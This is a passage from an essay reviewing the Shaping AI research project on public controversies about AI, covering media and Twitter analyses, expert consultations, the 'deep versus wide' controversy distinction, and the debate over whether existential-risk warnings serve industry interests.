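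The continuing monitoring suggests that German coverage kept its economic emphasis after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The claim that the press hardly presents AI as contested has become less accurate, at least for Britain. None of these studies applied one method to the same newspapers before and after the release, so the size of any change remains uncertain.

### Germany, the United States and China

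Katzenbach also studies who shapes the AI debate in a separate project, "Imaginaries of Artificial Intelligence". An imaginary here means a widely shared vision of a desirable or undesirable future. Researchers from Bremen and the University of Zurich compare Germany, the United States and China from 2012 to 2022. Shaping AI did not cover the United States or China. The German Research Foundation and its Swiss counterpart fund the work.

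The project's material includes news media, interviews, and posts from Twitter and its Chinese counterpart Weibo. The first results, reported in the University of Bremen's *Who Shapes the Discussion on AI*, come from Twitter. At first, private individuals ran many of the influential accounts in both Germany and the United States. Companies and other economic voices then became more influential, and from about 2019 more politicians and campaign groups joined the discussion. Businesses were more dominant in the United States throughout. Katzenbach suspects this is because so many AI companies have their headquarters there.

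The timing roughly matches that in the Canadian newspapers, where disputes also became more visible in the second half of the decade. But campaigners can post on Twitter without an editor's approval, so a wider range of voices on Twitter does not show that newspapers quoted a wider range of people.

*Negotiating the future of AI* (Richter, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, almost certainly grew out of this research. It covers the same three countries and uses a decade of Twitter data from Germany and the United States. Richter and Katzenbach had presented joint work on the subject at the Montreal symposium in 2023. For the thesis, Richter also interviewed more than 40 people from industry, government, universities, the media and civil society.

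These interviews suggest that technology leaders have growing power to set the agenda. This is compatible with the finding that the debate on Twitter became more varied if more people were joining a discussion whose subjects a few prominent people chose. Richter also notes that some companies both take part in the debate and own the platforms where it happens. Meta, for example, develops AI, publishes research on it and argues with governments about how to regulate it, while its social media platforms help determine which posts about AI people see.

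## Expert consultations and the argument about who gains from AI disputes

Newspapers and social media mostly contain disputes that have already attracted attention. To find others, the four teams used an online consultation to ask people who work on AI and society which controversies they considered most important. Poletti, Katzenbach and colleagues analysed the answers from all four countries.

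The teams counted as an expert anyone who had experience of an issue and was willing to debate it in good faith, so activists, policymakers and artists could take part alongside academics. The researchers call this a standpoint approach, which assumes that people in different positions know different things about a technology. For example, a lawyer who has challenged a police force over facial recognition may know more about how officers use it than the engineers who built it.

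### Frictions, topics and the move from deep to wide

Many of the answers described what the team calls "AI frictions", specific incidents in which an AI system in use causes demonstrable harm, trouble or protest. If a school introduces face recognition in its canteen, for instance, the system scans particular children, and their parents know whom to complain to. Sociologists usually use the word "controversy" for public disagreement between experts, which these answers did not describe. Another large group of answers concerned generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images, and was more abstract.

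Poletti and colleagues then looked at which topics appeared in the answers together with which frictions. Some invented numbers show the idea. Suppose 20 people name face recognition in schools and 15 of them also mention privacy. The friction then has a strong link to one topic. Suppose another 20 name ChatGPT, and two of them mention jobs, two mention cheating, two mention copyright, and so on through ten topics. ChatGPT then has many links, all of them weak. In the article's terms the first controversy is deep and the second is wide. (The British team used the same two words in a different sense, for patterns of replies on Twitter.)

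The article describes a shift from deep to wide controversies as a turning point in public debate about AI. It argues that this matters for democracy because a friction usually involves an organised group with something specific at stake, such as parents or patients, who can demand an answer from a school or a hospital. A wide controversy concerns everybody a little, so it is harder to say who should answer to whom.

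The dates make the shift hard to measure. The British team consulted its experts in autumn 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the full consultation ran until 2023. The later answers presumably came from Germany, France and Canada. If French respondents wrote more about ChatGPT than British ones, the reason could be a national difference or simply the later date. To separate the two, the teams would have had to ask everyone at the same time, or ask the same people twice. The consultation therefore cannot show how much ChatGPT changed the debate, or whether it changed it equally in all four countries.

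The British answers of 2021 also only partly fit this account. Face recognition was the most frequent concern, but Shaping AI reports that many respondents objected to AI in general, citing its lack of transparency, its use of data without consent, and the power of companies over research. They also named the language models GPT and BERT, and the British team dates the dispute over GPT to 2019. So at least some experts were already arguing about AI in general before the chatbot arrived, and the change after that may have been in how many other people joined them.

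A controversy may also be wide because the technology is new. People who have barely used a product can only give a long list of loosely connected things that might go wrong with it. Deep controversies may develop later, as particular groups run into particular problems. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI in scriptwriting. *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (Cheung, 2024) lists this among the early conflicts over generative AI. The writers were an organised group with a definite stake, and they knew which employers to bargain with.

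### The British cases and the "super-controversy"

The British team collected Twitter posts between January and June 2022 on six disputes from the consultation, according to the University of Warwick's *Mapping English-Language AI Research Controversies on Twitter, 2022*, a record of the team's data. The London workshop took up five of them: COMPAS, a hospital trust's sharing of patient data with Google's DeepMind, a study that claimed to detect sexual orientation from photographs, the "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models, and whether deep learning is the right way to achieve AI. Policymakers were prominent on Twitter only in the dispute about patient data.

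*The Shape-Shifter*, by Gobbo, Marres and colleagues, describes how the 35 workshop participants judged the disputes by cutting cardboard strips to different lengths, one for each of five scales. All five groups judged that power lay with a few actors. Many, but not all, also thought experts dominated the dispute. Several participants objected to having to choose a single position on a scale. One asked for a strip to be chopped into small pieces, and the COMPAS group compared its finished model to a statue and toppled it.

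The British team used this work to develop the idea of AI as a "super-controversy", in which many separate incidents are linked to one another and to structural problems such as discrimination and corporate power. The COMPAS group, for example, connected the racial bias in the scores to inequality in the United States and the size of its prison population. On that view, a better model would not solve most of the problem.

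People outside this circle may not make the same connections. *Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism* analyses 1,148,092 comments under 4,244 YouTube videos posted by the French broadcaster TF1 between March 2022 and May 2024, and compares AI with electric vehicles, nuclear technology and climate change. It finds only weak signs that a public had formed around AI as an issue. Most of the conflict in the comments was hostility towards elites and institutions, with AI as a symbol of their power. People who comment on news videos are not a representative sample of the French public, but the result suggests that the super-controversy may describe how specialists organise the subject better than how most people argue about it.

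The other teams also held workshops. For the French team, the workshops were part of the "participatory turn" that Gourlet, Ricci and Crépel call for in the project's special issue. On 5 October 2023, Shaping AI held a closed meeting in Berlin where people from science, politics and civil society assessed the German findings and discussed which disputes deserved more attention.

### Disputes that confirm authority

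Marres, Katzenbach, Munk and Jobin edited the special issue of the journal *Big Data & Society*, which appeared in 2025. Earlier scholars had valued technological disputes as openings for democracy, but the editors argue in their introduction that disputes about AI now often confirm the authority of experts and companies instead. The introduction's subtitle, "The controversy is not the situation", means that the public argument about AI is distinct from what happens to the people who live with the technology.

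According to Human-IST, the editors want researchers to connect controversies to the social frictions and political tensions that they "produce, conceal, mirror or amplify". The disputes from the British workshop, along with one case that the Berlin organisers worried about, can illustrate the four relations:

- A controversy *produces* a tension if the argument itself creates a new conflict. Participants in London thought that the Stochastic Parrots dispute might have made large technology companies less willing to support research on AI ethics.
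- It *conceals* one if it draws attention elsewhere. A week of headlines about human extinction may leave no room for a report on badly paid workers who label training data.
- It *mirrors* one if it reproduces a conflict that existed before. The quarrel over COMPAS followed the lines of a much older American conflict over race and punishment.
- It *amplifies* one if it makes a limited problem matter to many more people. The patient data case began with one agreement that did not follow existing standards, and it grew into a national argument about what technology companies may do with public data.

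The last example fits poorly with the editors' general claim, because it shows that a dispute started by experts can give other people a say. Shaping AI reports that the dispute helped empower regulators and let patients take part in the wider argument about health service contracts with Silicon Valley companies. Even here, though, the company got off lightly, since the regulator found the health service at fault and not DeepMind.

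In *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2023), another contributor to the issue, offers one explanation of how a dispute could strengthen the people it criticises. She asks why people treat AI as a single thing however much they disagree about it. People who argue that AI will save medicine and people who argue that it will end civilisation both assume that AI is one thing with enormous powers. This shared assumption helps to attract further investment, whoever wins the argument.

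*Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025), a study from outside the project, reaches a similar conclusion. It examines public statements by influential technology commentators and finds that they attribute agency to AI, which hides the people who develop it. The commentators' assumptions about time also leave less room for democratic intervention, because parliaments seem to have little to decide if AI will arrive soon and act by itself.

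### "Not my Existential Risk!"

HIIG's *Call for Interventions and Contributions* (2023), written for the project's final conference in Berlin in January 2024, makes the argument more bluntly. It complains that AI companies and scientists now dominate the discussion of both AI's dangers and its promise, and mentions engineers at OpenAI and the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It warns that activists, social scientists, critical journalists and artists may lose the little space they had in that discussion.

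On the first evening, the conference moved to the Museum of Communication for a public panel titled "Not my Existential Risk!". Katzenbach hosted and introduced it, and Marres moderated. The panellists were Brenda McPhail of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, Mark Scott of Politico, Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and Gloria González Fuster of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. HIIG's invitation, *Not my Existential Risk!*, is worded more cautiously than its title. It says "some" people think state and industry dominate the debate, and only asks whether extinction is among the risks that deserve priority.

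Neither text has a named author. Katzenbach shares responsibility for both as a conference organiser, but the wording may be somebody else's, and we can't infer the panellists' views from a panel's title. The introduction he signed with his three co-editors and the German project's closing summary for the DFG are safer guides to his own view. The summary claims that technology companies "began using the language of controversy strategically" as generative AI became prominent, and presented themselves as central even to the criticism of AI, but it does not claim that their warnings are false.

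AlgorithmWatch, which helped to organise the conference, goes further in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasting AI executives with the tobacco industry. Tobacco companies said the evidence of harm was too weak and called for more research. AI executives, on this account, talk up the threats their products might pose in the future so that people pay less attention to the harm those products do now.

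Critics have also taken this argument beyond universities to a parliament, so they are not entirely marginal. At a Belgian parliamentary committee hearing in January 2026, Dubois (2026) cited work by Marres and colleagues for the claim that large technology companies obscure their social and environmental responsibilities by appropriating controversies about AI.

### A warning can be useful and true

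"Strategically" is a claim about intentions, and the project's evidence is mostly about what people said in public. To show a strategy, one would want internal documents, or at least a regular pattern of companies warning about AI in public while lobbying against rules in private. The weaker claim that the warnings benefit the companies, whatever their motives, is easier to defend.

Even that claim is weak evidence about whether the warnings are right. A firm that makes flood barriers profits from worry about floods even where the danger is real. Finding out whether AI could cause a catastrophe requires examining what the systems can do and how well anyone can control them. Neither the consultation nor the analysis of public debate addresses that question.

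Many of the people who give these warnings also have no company to promote. Hinton had left Google in the spring of 2023, several months before the call for the Berlin conference listed him with "technologists and industry-based scientists". Yoshua Bengio is a university professor. By July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), London politicians had taken up the warning and accused the industry of racing towards superintelligence while admitting that it might threaten humanity.

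The editors could reply that they never objected to companies alone. Hinton and Bengio are still computer scientists, so the debate remains among computer scientists even if some reassure the public and others frighten it. This is a good reply on the question of authority, but it changes the complaint. If the problem is that technical experts have too much influence, it matters much less whether a company pays them, and the argument about corporate strategy is somewhat weaker.

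The project's own choice of experts needs the same scrutiny. The teams looked for people interested in AI and society, and the London workshop drew on the same circle. The organisations that Gobbo and colleagues mention include Amnesty, Article 19, two government offices, AstraZeneca, the property website Zoopla and the Serpentine Galleries, none of which is a leading AI developer. So it is not very surprising that every group found power concentrated in the technology industry, though they may well have been right. Researchers who work on catastrophic risk might have named different controversies and complained that newspapers overlooked them.

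There is also some doubt about how much attention extinction takes from other subjects. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a newcomer to AI safety, describes a randomised trial that the Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. The participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. Human extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. If the industry uses extinction to occupy the public's attention, this does not seem to work very well, though it may work better on governments.

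### Can a wide controversy hold anyone to account?

Britain shows how one government responded to the alarm that followed ChatGPT. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that talk of existential threats created a sense of crisis and that the British government changed its approach to AI in response. In late 2023 it hosted an international AI Safety Summit and began creating a public body for AI safety. Ulnicane, in *Governance fix?*, counts the summit among the first international initiatives devoted to generative AI. A broad, abstract controversy had led to a new institution within about a year, faster than many local complaints lead to a result.

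The institution also tested models for chemical, biological and cyber risks, for their ability to manipulate people and for their effects on society, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). But in 2025 the British government moved away from AI safety and closer to American priorities, and both governments refused to sign the statement of that year's Paris summit.

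Katzenbach and his co-authors could fairly cite part of this history in support of their argument. PRIO's *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus* finds that British policy after ChatGPT relied on the visions of private companies such as OpenAI. A body that tests models for dangers the industry has emphasised is useful, but it does not give a tenant or a job applicant any way to challenge a decision. Because the danger was a general one that affected everybody, no organised group was ready to defend the policy when ministers lost interest. This last point is an inference, but it is what we would expect from the distinction between deep and wide controversies.

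American state laws are harder to fit into the argument. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowing employees. New York's comparable law takes effect in January 2027. These laws respond to a broad controversy, since they cover general-purpose models rather than a particular use in a school or a court, yet they impose duties on specific companies. The likely reply is that the companies still write the frameworks themselves. This limits accountability, but the laws still achieve more than diffuse concern.

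The American midterm elections of November 2026 also cast doubt on the idea that local frictions have declined. The law firm WilmerHale notes that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, on electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and on children's use of chatbots. All three issues involve generative AI and concern people with something definite to lose. A survey of experts measures their attention, not the number of incidents, so frictions may have taken up a smaller share of what experts wrote in 2022 or 2023 without becoming rarer.

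However, the elections support the other half of the argument. Candidates chose issues on which particular voters could say how AI was harming them, which Poletti and colleagues see as the democratic strength of deep controversies. Such disputes also have a weakness, which the workshop's participants had already encountered in the case of COMPAS. Residents who stop a data centre gain a say over their own land and electricity, but not over the models its owner trains elsewhere.
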